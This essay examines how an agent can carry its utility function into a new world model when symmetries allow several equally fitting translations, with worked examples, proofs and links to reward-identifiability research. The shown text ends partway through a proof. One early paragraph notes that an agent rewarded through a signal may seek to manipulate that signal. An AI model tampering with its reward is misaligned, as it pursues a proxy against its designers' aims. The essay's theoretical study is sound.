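# When It Does Not Matter Which Translation of Its Goals an Agent Adopts

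## How a goal is translated between world models, and why several translations can fit

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of how its surroundings work and a way of ranking the outcomes it might bring about. Artificial intelligence researchers call the first a world model, or ontology. It consists of a set of states, with rules for how the states change and what the agent observes in each. The ranking usually takes the form of a utility function, which gives each state in the world model a number for how good the agent takes it to be. When the agent replaces its model with a better one, its goal is still defined in terms of the old states, which may have no counterpart in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

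De Blanc gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent can calculate its utility from the atoms in its model. If it then adopts a quantum model, which has no clearly defined atoms, the old calculation no longer works. This problem may be quite general. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which include things like tables and chairs.

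A designer can try to avoid the problem by defining the utility function over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may seek to manipulate. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a later treatment of rewards that an agent cannot directly perceive, also avoids translating a reward function from one ontology into another, whereas De Blanc addresses translation directly.

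### A robot with two rooms

For example, suppose a robot moves between two sealed rooms, A and B. It has two actions, "stay" and "switch", and its only sensor is a thermometer that reads 20 degrees in both rooms. Its world model has two states, one for each room. In the model, "switch" takes the robot to the other room, "stay" leaves it where it is, and each room produces a reading of 20. Its utility function gives 1 to room A and 0 to room B.

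Now the robot gets a new model with the same rules as before, but with states called 1 and 2. To carry its goal across, the robot needs a translation, which is a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. It can then give each new state the utility of the corresponding old state. One possible map pairs 1 with A and 2 with B, and another pairs 1 with B and 2 with A. Both are isomorphisms, meaning that they match the states one to one, and matched states respond the same way to every action and give the same readings. But the robot will try to be in state 1 if it uses the first map and in state 2 if it uses the second.

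There are two candidates because swapping A and B throughout the old model leaves every rule unchanged. A rearrangement that preserves all of a model's structure is called a symmetry, or automorphism. Applying a symmetry of the old model after an isomorphism always gives another isomorphism, and every isomorphism between the two models can be obtained this way from any one of them. Two isomorphic models therefore have as many isomorphisms between them as either has symmetries, counting the symmetry that moves nothing.

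A symmetry is more than the freedom to rename states. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) contains a theorem about models much like the robot's but without actions. Under the theorem's conditions, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines all the model's parameters, up to swapping the labels of the hidden states. This freedom to swap labels exists whether or not the model has a symmetry, and it causes no problem for translation. If someone renames the states of an asymmetric model, the rules change along with the names, so an agent can still find each state by its role. In the two-room model, the exchange leaves the rules unchanged, so a state's role no longer identifies it.

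### De Blanc's method

De Blanc uses finite state models. At each time step, such a model takes in the agent's action, enters a hidden state, and outputs a sensor reading. The next state depends, with some randomness, on the current state and the action, while the reading depends only on the state. The whole model can be written as a few matrices. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each current state, and a single output matrix A has columns that give the probabilities of the readings in each state. The available actions (motor symbols) and possible readings (sensor symbols) belong to the agent's body, so de Blanc keeps them the same in both models. The field still sets the problem up in roughly this way. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines a world model as an observation rule plus a transition rule, though the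 utility function there rates whole trajectories instead of single states.

The agent has a utility function U on its old model, O₀, and needs one on its new model, O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and uses U∘φ, which applies φ first and then U, as the new utility function. The map goes from new to old because U is defined on the old model. It may be stochastic, assigning each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

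De Blanc asks three things of φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models. How anyone has labelled the states is irrelevant.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

De Blanc concedes that the second requirement may seem unnecessary, since an agent has no reason to exchange its model for an isomorphic one. It matters as a special case of the third, which covers situations that do arise, because two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

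To find a map that is as close to an isomorphism as possible, de Blanc introduces a companion map from O₀ back to O₁. The paper writes it φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so this report calls it ψ. The idea comes from bisimulation in computer science, where two systems count as equivalent when each can simulate the other. If φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and ψ translates that prediction back, the result should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

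De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Levine explains in terms of surprise. An observer who gave an event probability p and then sees it happen has a surprise of −log p, which is zero if the event seemed certain and large if it seemed nearly impossible. The divergence is the average extra surprise of an observer who trusts an approximation instead of the true distribution. If a coin always lands heads and a forecaster always gives even odds, the extra surprise is one bit per toss. The divergence is zero only when the approximation matches the truth exactly, and it is infinite when the approximation rules out something that actually happens.

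Writing D for the sum of the divergences over the columns of two matrices, with the true distribution first, φ and ψ should make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(De Blanc's displayed formula has both maps around the sensor matrices as well, which makes the dimensions fail to match. The text beside it gives the form above.)

In an early online discussion of *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, one commenter found the choice of divergence unmotivated and worried that it is asymmetric, since the divergence of P from Q generally differs from that of Q from P. The lack of motivation is a fair complaint. The asymmetry seems less serious, because swapping the old and new models, along with φ and ψ, only reorders the four terms in the total. Another commenter thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies raises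 so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm is premature at best. The symmetry argument below gives that worry some support.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor, or just possibly one step short of it, and that any other answer would be strange.

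The search used hill-climbing: start from random values for φ and ψ, and keep making small changes that improve the score until none does. It found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves although better ones may exist elsewhere. The best result of ten runs was this:

| New cell | Old cell under φ | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
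| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

As expected, φ maps the right end of the new model to the right end of the old one. The extra cell in the middle has no counterpart in the old model, so φ splits it almost evenly between its two neighbours. The split has no effect with this goal because both neighbours have utility 0. If the goal were to stand in the third of the old model's four cells, the new middle cell would have utility 0.496 and the cell to its right would have utility 1.

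De Blanc also observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the ends and fairly true of the old corridor's inner cells, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but the new middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. This one toy corridor shows little more than that the score can be best where we would intuitively expect it to be.

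Although the corridor looks symmetric, De Blanc's score excludes a translation that flips it end for end and sends the agent to the left wall. Under the flipped map, the old model predicts the "right end" reading with certainty in the cell where the new model predicts the "left end" reading with certainty, so the penalty is infinite. The actions would exclude this translation even if the sensor could only tell an end from the middle, because "left" is the same action in both models but has different effects at the two ends. A step left changes nothing at the left wall but moves the agent one cell inward from the right wall.

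De Blanc's translation keeps the action labels the same, but some other formalisms let them change. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, contrasts bisimulation, which compares what the same action does in two states, with a looser relation called a homomorphism, which can match different actions in different states. In Rosas's example of walking, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and the left leg when the right one is. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) builds such symmetries into reinforcement learning by pairing each transformation of the states with a transformation of the actions. Flipping the corridor would be a symmetry if an agent could swap "left" with "right" and swap the two end readings. De Blanc's agent cannot do this because its translation keeps the motor and sensor labels fixed.

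Local optima are a separate problem from symmetry, although the two often occur together. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, match three-dimensional shapes by structure alone, pairing points so that distances within one shape agree as well as possible with distances within the other. They matched two poses of a human figure from 500 random starts and found 25 distinct local minima, which corresponded to permutations of body parts, with an arm where a leg should be or left where right should be. Left–right symmetry dominated their picture of the possible solutions. The correct alignment still had the best score and attracted more of the random starts than any other minimum. Repeating or improving the search can help with local optima of this kind, but not when several solutions tie for the best score.

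### Where the requirements conflict

De Blanc does not discuss what happens when the old model has a symmetry. One can derive the answer from the paper's requirements in a few lines, and it raises a difficulty for them.

Suppose that a rule takes in the two models and returns a map φ. Label-independence, the first requirement, means that if someone renames the old states by a permutation π, the rule must return the same map with the new names in it, which is π∘φ. Now let the renaming be a symmetry σ of the old model. Renaming by σ leaves the old model exactly as it was, so the rule has the same input as before and must return the same output, φ. By label-independence, the output must also be σ∘φ. Hence

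φ = σ∘φ.

Suppose also that the new model is isomorphic to the old. The second requirement then makes φ an isomorphism, and applying its inverse on the right of both sides shows that σ is the identity. Therefore, no rule can meet both requirements when the old model has a symmetry other than the identity.

The two-room robot shows the conflict in its simplest form. If a rule pairs 1 with A, it must pair 1 with B when A and B swap names. But swapping the names leaves the model unchanged, so the rule would have to pair 1 with both A and B.

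Falling back on the third requirement does not help. The equation φ = σ∘φ holds for any new model, and it forces φ to give equal probability to any two old states that σ exchanges. If σ moves an old state, φ can never assign that state a probability above one half. φ therefore cannot be nearly an isomorphism, because it would have to assign that state a probability close to 1 for some new state.

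The same obstacle arises in neural networks. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, which is what label-independence requires of a translation rule. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) starts from the lemma that an equivariant function's output always has at least the symmetry of its input. The paper's example is the curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is symmetric about zero and has two equally low points, at 1 and −1. An equivariant network that has to find the lowest point can return neither, so it returns their average, 0, where the curve has a local maximum. A function that can return a set can give both low points and remain equivariant.

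When several maps fit, a translation rule has the same two options. It can return an average of the maps, which for the two-room robot sends each new state to A or B with probability one half. Each new state then has a utility of one half, so the robot no longer prefers any state to another. Or the rule can return the whole set of maps that fit and leave open which one the agent is to use.

In the two-room case, de Blanc's score ranks the two isomorphisms equally, since each has a total divergence of zero. The blurred map has a divergence of at least eight bits because it turns every certain prediction about the next room into a 50/50 one, which adds one bit for each of two rooms, under each of two actions, in each of two directions. So the score ignores labels, as de Blanc wanted, but it selects a pair of maps rather than one. A hill-climbing run ends at one of the pair, depending on its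 random starting values. The first requirement still holds if it applies only to the score, and perhaps that is all de Blanc meant. That reading removes the contradiction but still leaves two translations.

The corridor has the same problem if the agent has a slightly different body. Suppose its actions are "step forward" and "turn around", and its sensor reports only whether there is a wall directly ahead. A state now consists of a position and a heading. Flipping the corridor and reversing the heading then leaves every rule unchanged, without relabelling actions or readings. For example, facing the left wall from the leftmost cell is like facing the right wall from the rightmost. The agent's goal of standing at the right end therefore has two equally good translations, one for each end of the longer corridor. Averaging them does less damage than it did to the two-room robot. If the translations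 map ends to ends, as de Blanc's did, the average gives each end a value of one half and the cells between them zero. The agent still wants to stand at an end but no longer prefers one end to the other.

To get a single sharp translation, an agent needs information from outside the structure being compared. Xie and Smidt draw an extra input at random from a purpose-built set, and the network uses it to choose among the equivalent answers. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) also describes a network with an auxiliary input, designed so that only the chosen symmetries remain. For another pair of human figures, Houry and colleagues specified five matching points by hand, at the top of the skull and the tips of the arms and legs, so that the search would end at the alignment they wanted.

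The difficulty cannot arise in some models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. They find that for Alice to be sure her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, hers must meet two conditions. Separate parts of the observations must be independent of each other given its value, and each part alone must be enough to determine it. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas. No symmetry can exchange the values of such a variable, because the exchange would change the readings. The two-room robot's location fails the second condition, because it cannot be determined from a thermometer that always reads 20. Their guarantee therefore does not cover the states that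 a symmetry exchanges.

Those states can still have different utilities, as rooms A and B do. Every map in the set reproduces the old model's predictions equally well, and the choice among them doesn't matter if they all lead the agent to rank its options in the same way. The two-room robot's maps lead to different rankings, since under one map the robot stays in the room that it leaves under the other. We still need to ask whether it matters which map the robot uses.

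## A test for whether the choice of translation matters

Let φ be one structure-preserving translation and σ a symmetry of the old model, so that σ∘φ is another. With the first translation, the agent gives a new state s the utility U(φ(s)). With the second, it gives s the utility U(σ(φ(s))). The choice between them is harmless if the agent ranks its options the same way in both cases. Since φ matches the states of the two models one to one, every option in the new model has a counterpart in the old one, and we can make the comparison there:

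φ and σ∘φ are interchangeable exactly when U and U∘σ rank every option alike.

Here U∘σ assigns each old state the utility of the state σ maps it to. In the two-room model, U ranks room A first but U∘σ ranks room B first, so the robot's goal fails the test.

This condition puts no limits on which goals an agent may have, so people who disagree about whether symmetric states must have equal value can all accept it. They disagree about what it means when the condition fails. The goal might be confused, the model might leave something out, or the agent might just need more information.

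The result of the test can depend on what counts as an option. If the agent only chooses between outcomes that are certain, U and U∘σ must rank the states in the same order. If it also chooses between gambles, which it ranks by expected utility, the sizes of the differences in utility matter too. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) recall the standard result that two utility functions give the same preferences over all gambles exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So with gambles the condition is U∘σ = aU + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

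### Symmetries that return everything to its place

A symmetry has finite order if repeating it some number n of times returns every state to its place. Swapping the two rooms has finite order, for example, because doing it twice puts them back where they were. In a model with finitely many states, every symmetry has finite order, which makes the test much simpler, because σ then passes only if U∘σ = U.

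The proof is short and needs only certain outcomes.

1. Suppose U and U∘σ put the states in the same order. Then states with equal utility under U have equal utility under U∘σ, and a state with higher utility under U has higher utility under U∘σ. So there is a strictly increasing function f with U∘σ = f(U).
2. Applying σ a second time applies f a second time, since U(σ(σ(s))) = f(U(σ(s))) = f(f(U(s))). After n applications, σ has returned every state to its place, so f applied n times must return every utility to its starting value.
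3. Suppose f(u) > u for some utility u. Because f is increasing, f(f(u)) > f(u) > u, and further applications only raise the value. It can never come back to u, which contradicts step 2. If f(u) < u, the same argument works with the signs reversed. Hence f(u) = u for every utility, and U∘σ = U.

If σ took some state to a better one, it would take that one to a better one still, and so on. But after n steps this chain returns to the first state, which cannot be better than itself.

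The argument also works for a limited set of options, provided that σ turns every option in the set into another option in the set. Otherwise, requiring U∘σ = U can be too strict. For example, if the door between the two rooms jams, the robot can only stay where it is, whichever translation it adopts.

In finite models like de Blanc's, then, the choice of translation does not matter when U has the same value throughout each orbit, the set of states that the symmetries can reach from a given state. If U is invariant in this way, all the maps φ that fit give the same utility function U∘φ, as does their average. A rule that ignores labels can therefore return a single utility function even where it cannot return a single map, which removes the practical side of the conflict between de Blanc's requirements.

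### A symmetry that never returns

Now take an endless line of unmarked cells, numbered by the integers, on which an agent can step left or right. Let the utility U of a cell be its number, so that further right is better. Shifting every cell one place to the right is a symmetry, and it changes U to U + 1. This raises the expected utility of every option by 1, so no comparison between options changes. The choice of translation therefore doesn't matter, even though U is not invariant. The proof above doesn't apply because repeated shifts never return a cell to its starting place.

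The choice of translation does matter for some goals on the line that favour the right. If the utility of cell k is 2ᵏ, a shift multiplies every utility by the same positive number, which again leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. If the utility is k³, a shift preserves the order of the cells but can change preferences between gambles. Offered cell 1 for certain or an even chance of cells 0 and 2, the agent compares 1 with an expected utility of 4 and takes the gamble. Under a translation shifted two places to the left, the same offer is cell −1 for certain or an even chance of cells −2 and 0. The agent then compares −1 with −4 and takes the certain cell. So this agent would need to know which cell is number 0, even though it wants to go right under every translation.

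An infinite model can also have symmetries of finite order, such as a swap of two members of an infinite population, and the proof holds unchanged for these symmetries.

### A ring of six cells

Suppose the line is joined into a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The agent can step left or right, its sensor gives the same reading everywhere, and its utility depends on the cell where it stops. Unlike de Blanc's corridor, the ring has no ends for the sensor to detect, so nothing distinguishes its cells. Rotating the ring by any number of cells preserves every rule, so there are six symmetries, including rotation by zero. As in the corridor, flipping is not a symmetry because the actions keep their labels.

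If the agent's new model is also an unmarked ring of six cells, there are six structure-preserving translations. They don't always give six different utility functions, however. Two symmetries σ and τ give the same one when U∘σ = U∘τ, which happens exactly when undoing τ and then applying σ leaves U unchanged. The symmetries therefore fall into batches of equal size, each as large as the set of symmetries that leave U unchanged, and

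number of distinct translated utilities = number of symmetries ÷ number of symmetries that leave U unchanged.

If the goal is to be at cell 3, only the rotation by zero leaves U unchanged, so there are six translated utilities. If the goal is to be on an even cell, rotations by zero, two and four cells leave U unchanged, so there are two translated utilities. If U is constant, all six rotations leave it unchanged, so there is only one. By the proof above, any two distinct translated utilities on a finite model rank some pair of states differently. The number of translated utilities is therefore the number of different rankings the agent might end up with, and the choice of translation is harmless only when there is just one.

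The count does not measure how strongly the rankings disagree, and a goal with more translations can have milder disagreement between them. The two translations of "be on an even cell" are exact opposites, since every cell good under one is bad under the other. Any two translations of "be at cell 3" disagree about only two cells and agree that the other four are worthless. Skalse and Abate define a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions rank all courses of action alike and is never more than 1. A small distance guarantees that an agent acting on the wrong function loses little. Adapted to one-off choices, their standard version subtracts the average from each utility function, scales the result to length one, and halves the distance between the two results. This gives a distance of 1 between the two translations of the even-cell goal and about 0.77 between any two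 translations of the cell-3 goal.

### Where the agent thinks it is

So far the test has compared only goals. But an agent acts on both its goal and a belief about its current state, so the translation may have to include both.

Suppose the agent believes it stands at cell 0 and wants to be at cell 3. Call the new cells a to f, going right. One map pairs a with 0, so the agent takes itself to be at a and its goal to be at d. The next map pairs b with 0, so it takes itself to be at b and its goal to be at e. The agent describes its plan differently under each of the six maps, but it walks three steps right under all of them. Three steps left would work equally well, because the goal is on the opposite side of the ring.

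Things are different if the new model comes with its own estimate of where the agent is. Say that this estimate is cell a and that the agent translates only its goal. Exactly one of the six maps pairs a with 0, and under that map the goal is at d. An agent that picks a map at random will pick the wrong cell five times in six. The general figure is 1 minus 1 divided by the number of distinct translated utilities:

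| Goal on the ring | Rotations that leave U unchanged | Distinct translated utilities | Chance that a random map gives the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at cell 3 | 1 | 6 | 5/6 |
| Be at cell 0 or cell 3 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Be on an even cell | 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| All cells equally good | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The two-room robot follows the same pattern. If it believes it is in room A and translates this belief along with its goal, it will stay put under either map. The two maps lead to different actions only if the robot has a separate reason to think it is in state 1.

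In a third case, the agent has no idea where it is in the new model and gives each of the six cells a probability of one sixth. Wherever it walks, each cell keeps that probability, so all its plans are equally good under every map. The choice of map makes no difference here, but only because the agent can no longer pursue its goal.

### Ambiguity that a decision can tolerate

Researchers in reward learning face a problem of the same form. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent can take, and a learning algorithm tries to infer the function from data such as an expert's behaviour or a person's comparisons of two behaviours. Many reward functions may fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general way to decide when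 this is a problem.

They represent a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the data that R would produce given unlimited sampling. Two reward functions belong to the same block if f returns the same data for both, so they cannot be distinguished using any amount of this data. These blocks form the invariance partition of f. They represent the intended use of the learned reward as a second function, g. For example, g(R) might be the best policy under R, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Each block of g's invariance partition contains reward functions that are equally good for that use.

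Skalse and colleagues define f as no more ambiguous than g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Each block of f then lies inside a block of g, so whichever reward the algorithm chooses will give the right result. They then say that the application tolerates the ambiguity of the data. The same is true of any application that can be computed from g. For example, if the data determine how the agent should rank its policies, they also determine which policy is best.

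To apply this to translation, let V be a utility function on the new model. The data f(V) is the structure of V, meaning everything one can state about V without naming particular cells. On the ring, f(V) includes the fact that V has one good cell and five bad ones, but not which cell is good. The block of V is its orbit, the set of utility functions one can get from V by applying the symmetries. The application g(V) is the decision, given by the ranking of options under V. An agent's choice of translation is harmless when g is constant on the block that contains its translated goal.

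This test is a little weaker than the definition Skalse and colleagues use, which covers every block at once. Their requirement is too strong for translation. If a model has a symmetry that moves some state s, the goal of being at s fails the test, so only models without symmetries could tolerate the ambiguity for every possible goal. An agent that knows its own goal needs to check only one block.

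The two answers on the ring correspond to two different applications. When g takes a belief and a goal together and returns a plan, it returns the same plan for all six translated pairs, so it tolerates the ambiguity. When the belief is fixed and g takes only the goal, the plan depends on which translation is used. Skalse and colleagues assume that there is a true reward function for the algorithm to find. Whether one translation of a goal is the true one may be disputed, but we can check whether all the candidates lead to the same decision without settling that.

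They found that, in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they studied are good enough for computing a best policy. The notable exception is error-free comparisons, which show which of two pieces of behaviour is better but not by how much. That may not be enough when actions have uncertain results, just as the order of the cells on the line was not enough for the agent with utility k³. Comparisons by a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative if the judge errs more often when the two behaviours are close in value, because the error rate then shows the size of the difference.

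They also proved that two sources of information together leave less ambiguity than either leaves alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. Suppose the agent on the ring learns only that cell d has utility 1. It then knows nothing about the utilities of the other five cells. The structure alone leaves six candidates for the goal "be at cell 3", but combining it with the utility of cell d leaves only one.

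### Rewards collected along the way

The proof that U must be invariant applies to utilities of final states. An agent that collects rewards as it goes has somewhat more room. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike, in a given environment, exactly when one can turn the first into the second by a combination of three changes:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive constant;
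- redistributing reward among the possible results of an action, while keeping the action's expected reward the same;
- potential shaping, which in effect lends the agent a sum of reward when it enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves.

With potential shaping, the translated rewards differ but the choice among them is harmless. Suppose the agent on the ring values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its present value. It gains 0.9 for entering cell 3 and loses 1 for leaving it on the next step. At the moment of entry, that later loss is worth 0.9, so it cancels the gain. If the agent starts at cell 3, it loses 1 whichever way it goes. All policies are therefore equally good from any starting cell. Each of the six translations attaches this gain and loss to a different cell, and none of them affects what the agent should do.

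### When the rules change

Two of those changes depend on the environment. Redistribution depends on how likely each result of an action is, and potential shaping depends on how the agent discounts later rewards. Rewards that are equivalent in one environment may therefore not be equivalent in another.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a grid whose edges wrap around. At first the floor is slippery. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, including diagonals, −1 for any move to the left, including diagonals, and 0 for a move straight up or down. A second gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the opposite signs on the left. Trying to go right has an expected reward of 1 under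 both functions, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left has an expected reward of −1 under both, and trying to go up or down has 0. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward under both functions while the floor is slippery. If the floor dries and every move goes where the agent intends, the first function rewards it for going right and the second for going left.

Even a small change of rules can make the choice of translation matter. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, with rewards x and y, and we know from the data that its expected reward is 1. Then x/2 + y/2 = 1. If the probabilities later become 0.6 and 0.4, the expected reward is 0.6x + 0.4y, which the data don't determine. With x = −9 and y = 11, for instance, it is −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the two sets of probabilities differ, for any value, some reward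 function fits the old data and has that expected reward under the new rules. This is because two different probability distributions give two independent linear equations, which always have a common solution.

This is a worst-case result. The example needs large rewards of opposite sign, and a learner that prefers simple rewards may never arrive at them. A change in discounting can have the same effect, because the loan and its repayment no longer cancel. In the earlier example, if the agent values a reward one step later at only 0.5, it gains 0.9 and loses only 0.5 by visiting cell 3, so it has a reason to go there. If agents do not discount exponentially, the problem can arise even when the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2025) found in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that such agents' behaviour generally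 leaves too much ambiguity for a learner to identify the correct best policy.

The result about changed probabilities also requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action. De Blanc's utility functions are defined on states alone, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, but the choice of translation can still become harmful when the rules change.

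Suppose the two-room robot also has a charging room, C, where its thermometer reads 25. A third action, "charge", takes it to C from anywhere, and "switch" has no effect there. The robot's utilities are 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B. Swapping A and B is still a symmetry, but the best plan under either map is to go to C, so the ambiguity is tolerable if we only ask which plan is best. If the door to C locks, however, a robot that knows it is in state 1 will stay there under one map and switch rooms under the other. The stricter test, which compares the rankings of all options, would have revealed this problem in advance because A and B have different utilities.

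Carrying the belief along with the goal gives no lasting protection either. Suppose the agent on the ring has settled on one of the six maps when a wall goes up between cells c and d of its new model. The wall blocks the rightward path to the goal under three of the maps and the leftward path under the other three, so the agent should walk left if its map is one of the first three and right otherwise.

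No change of rules can do this when U∘σ = U, because the translations then give every new state the same utility. The guarantee is slightly weaker when the utilities differ by a constant, as on the endless line. Suppose the agent on the line collects the number of its cell at every step, and walls then confine it to its current cell with only a switch that ends the run. If a translation numbers that cell −1, the agent should press the switch at once, but if the numbering shifts by two, the cell is number 1 and the agent should never press it.

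## The view that indistinguishable states should have equal value

The choice of translation never matters to an agent whose utility function has the same value throughout each orbit. One could therefore avoid the problem by holding that agents ought to have such utility functions. An early online response to de Blanc's paper partly took this view. It proposed that agents have preferences about utility functions themselves ("meta-preferences") and use them to settle whatever a translation leaves open. One of these preferences concerns symmetry. If a group of rearrangements of the states is compatible with the way the agent's actions work, the agent should strongly prefer utility functions that the whole group leaves unchanged. (A group is a collection in which we can undo any rearrangement, or do one after another, without leaving the collection.)

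The proposal takes the map φ as given and requires only that the new states φ sends to an old state have, on average, that old state's utility. Suppose the two-room robot's new model divides room A into two alcoves that look alike and respond alike to every action. Their average utility must be 1, so their utilities could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or many other pairs. The symmetry preference selects 1 and 1, which seems right because nothing in the old goal favoured one alcove over the other.

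But the preference doesn't help with rooms A and B. When the two models match one to one, each old room has a single counterpart, so any given φ fixes the new utilities at 1 and 0, with no choice left to make. To remove the ambiguity between different maps, we would have to make the preference a requirement and apply it to the old goal too. The result is the view that states exchanged by a symmetry should have equal value, which implies that the robot should never have preferred room A to room B.

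The symmetries must also preserve what the agent observes, a condition that the original proposal leaves out. If the agent observed 20 degrees in room A and 25 in room B, swapping the rooms would still be compatible with the actions "stay" and "switch". Without this condition, the preference would count against wanting to be in the warmer room, which is a sensible goal.

### The ethical argument

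Moral philosophers have long defended a similar idea. In *Universalizability* (1979), Wlodek Rabinowicz studies the principle that the moral properties of things do not depend on which individual is which. If x is better than y, this is not because x is x or y is y. If one person has a duty to help another, this is not because they are those two particular people. Rabinowicz also states the principle in terms of similarity, saying that anything exactly like x in all qualitative respects must have exactly similar moral properties. A respect is qualitative if we can describe it without naming an individual. Being happy is qualitative, for instance, but loving Barack Obama is not.

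A review of *Universalizability* gives a formal version of this view in terms of possible worlds. Suppose Ann owes Ben money in one world, and a second world is just like it except that Ben owes Ann money. If there is a world where everyone meets the first world's obligations and Ann pays Ben, there must be a similar world where everyone meets the second world's obligations and Ben pays Ann.

The principle implies that the two rooms are equally good, if they are comparable at all. Suppose room A is better than room B. Swapping them gives each room the other's role and changes nothing else. If A's advantage does not depend on which room is A, then B must also be better than A. Both cannot be true, so neither room is better.

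The best-known defence of universalizability comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought it followed from the meaning of moral words. On his account, as described in *Impartiality and Consistency* (1961), anyone who thinks that Jones ought to do something must also think that Smith ought to do it in the same circumstances. Accepting this does not commit a speaker to any moral position, because it only clarifies what a moral judgement is. In a passage quoted in *Hare's Error*, Hare defines universalizability as the property of "being governed by a universal quantifier and not containing individual constants", which means that the judgement applies to everything of a certain kind and uses no names. Such a judgement can still be very specific. The goal "be in a room that is at 20 degrees and has a charging point by the door" would meet this definition, but "be in room A" would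 not.

Hare's attempt to derive the principle from logic is not generally accepted. Tomita (2020), in *Universalizability and the Logic of Normative Practice*, mentions a difficulty that critics find in it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, future philosophers are unlikely to accept Hare's theory as logically valid. But the principle doesn't need Hare's derivation. *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism* starts from the idea that two people who are qualitatively exactly alike must be morally alike, and many philosophers accept this whatever they think about moral language.

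Askell (2018) gives a more direct argument in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*. Suppose you know every qualitative fact about two possible worlds, including how many people live in each and how happy they are. If the principle were false, you might still not know which world was better until you learned that the president was Obama and not someone exactly like him, which seems wrong. I put more weight on this argument than on Hare's because it relies only on a judgement about cases.

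However, both arguments concern moral value, and not every goal is a moral judgement. A robot's goal of staying in room A does not imply that room A is better for everyone, and people who love someone do not usually think that an exact copy would do as well. Universalizability therefore gives a strong reason for equal value when an agent's utility function is meant to measure how good things are overall, but a weaker reason, or perhaps none, when it only records what somebody wants.

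### What reinforcement learning adds

Even if two states are equally good in themselves, one might be a better place to start from. A theorem in reinforcement learning rules this out for states that a symmetry exchanges. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, use it to help robot arms learn faster. Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that this leads to state s′. A symmetry g sends state s to gs and action a to ga. (In the two-room model, actions keep their labels, so ga is just a.) Wang and colleagues assume that, for every symmetry in a group,

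R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and T(gs, ga, gs′) = T(s, a, s′).

Let Q\*(s, a) be the most reward an agent can expect in the long run if it starts by taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The theorem is that Q\*(gs, ga) = Q\*(s, a). So if a is the best action in s, then ga is the best action in gs.

*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on traffic control, contains a proof by repeated updates:

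1. Start with an estimate Q₀ that is zero everywhere. Every symmetry leaves it unchanged.
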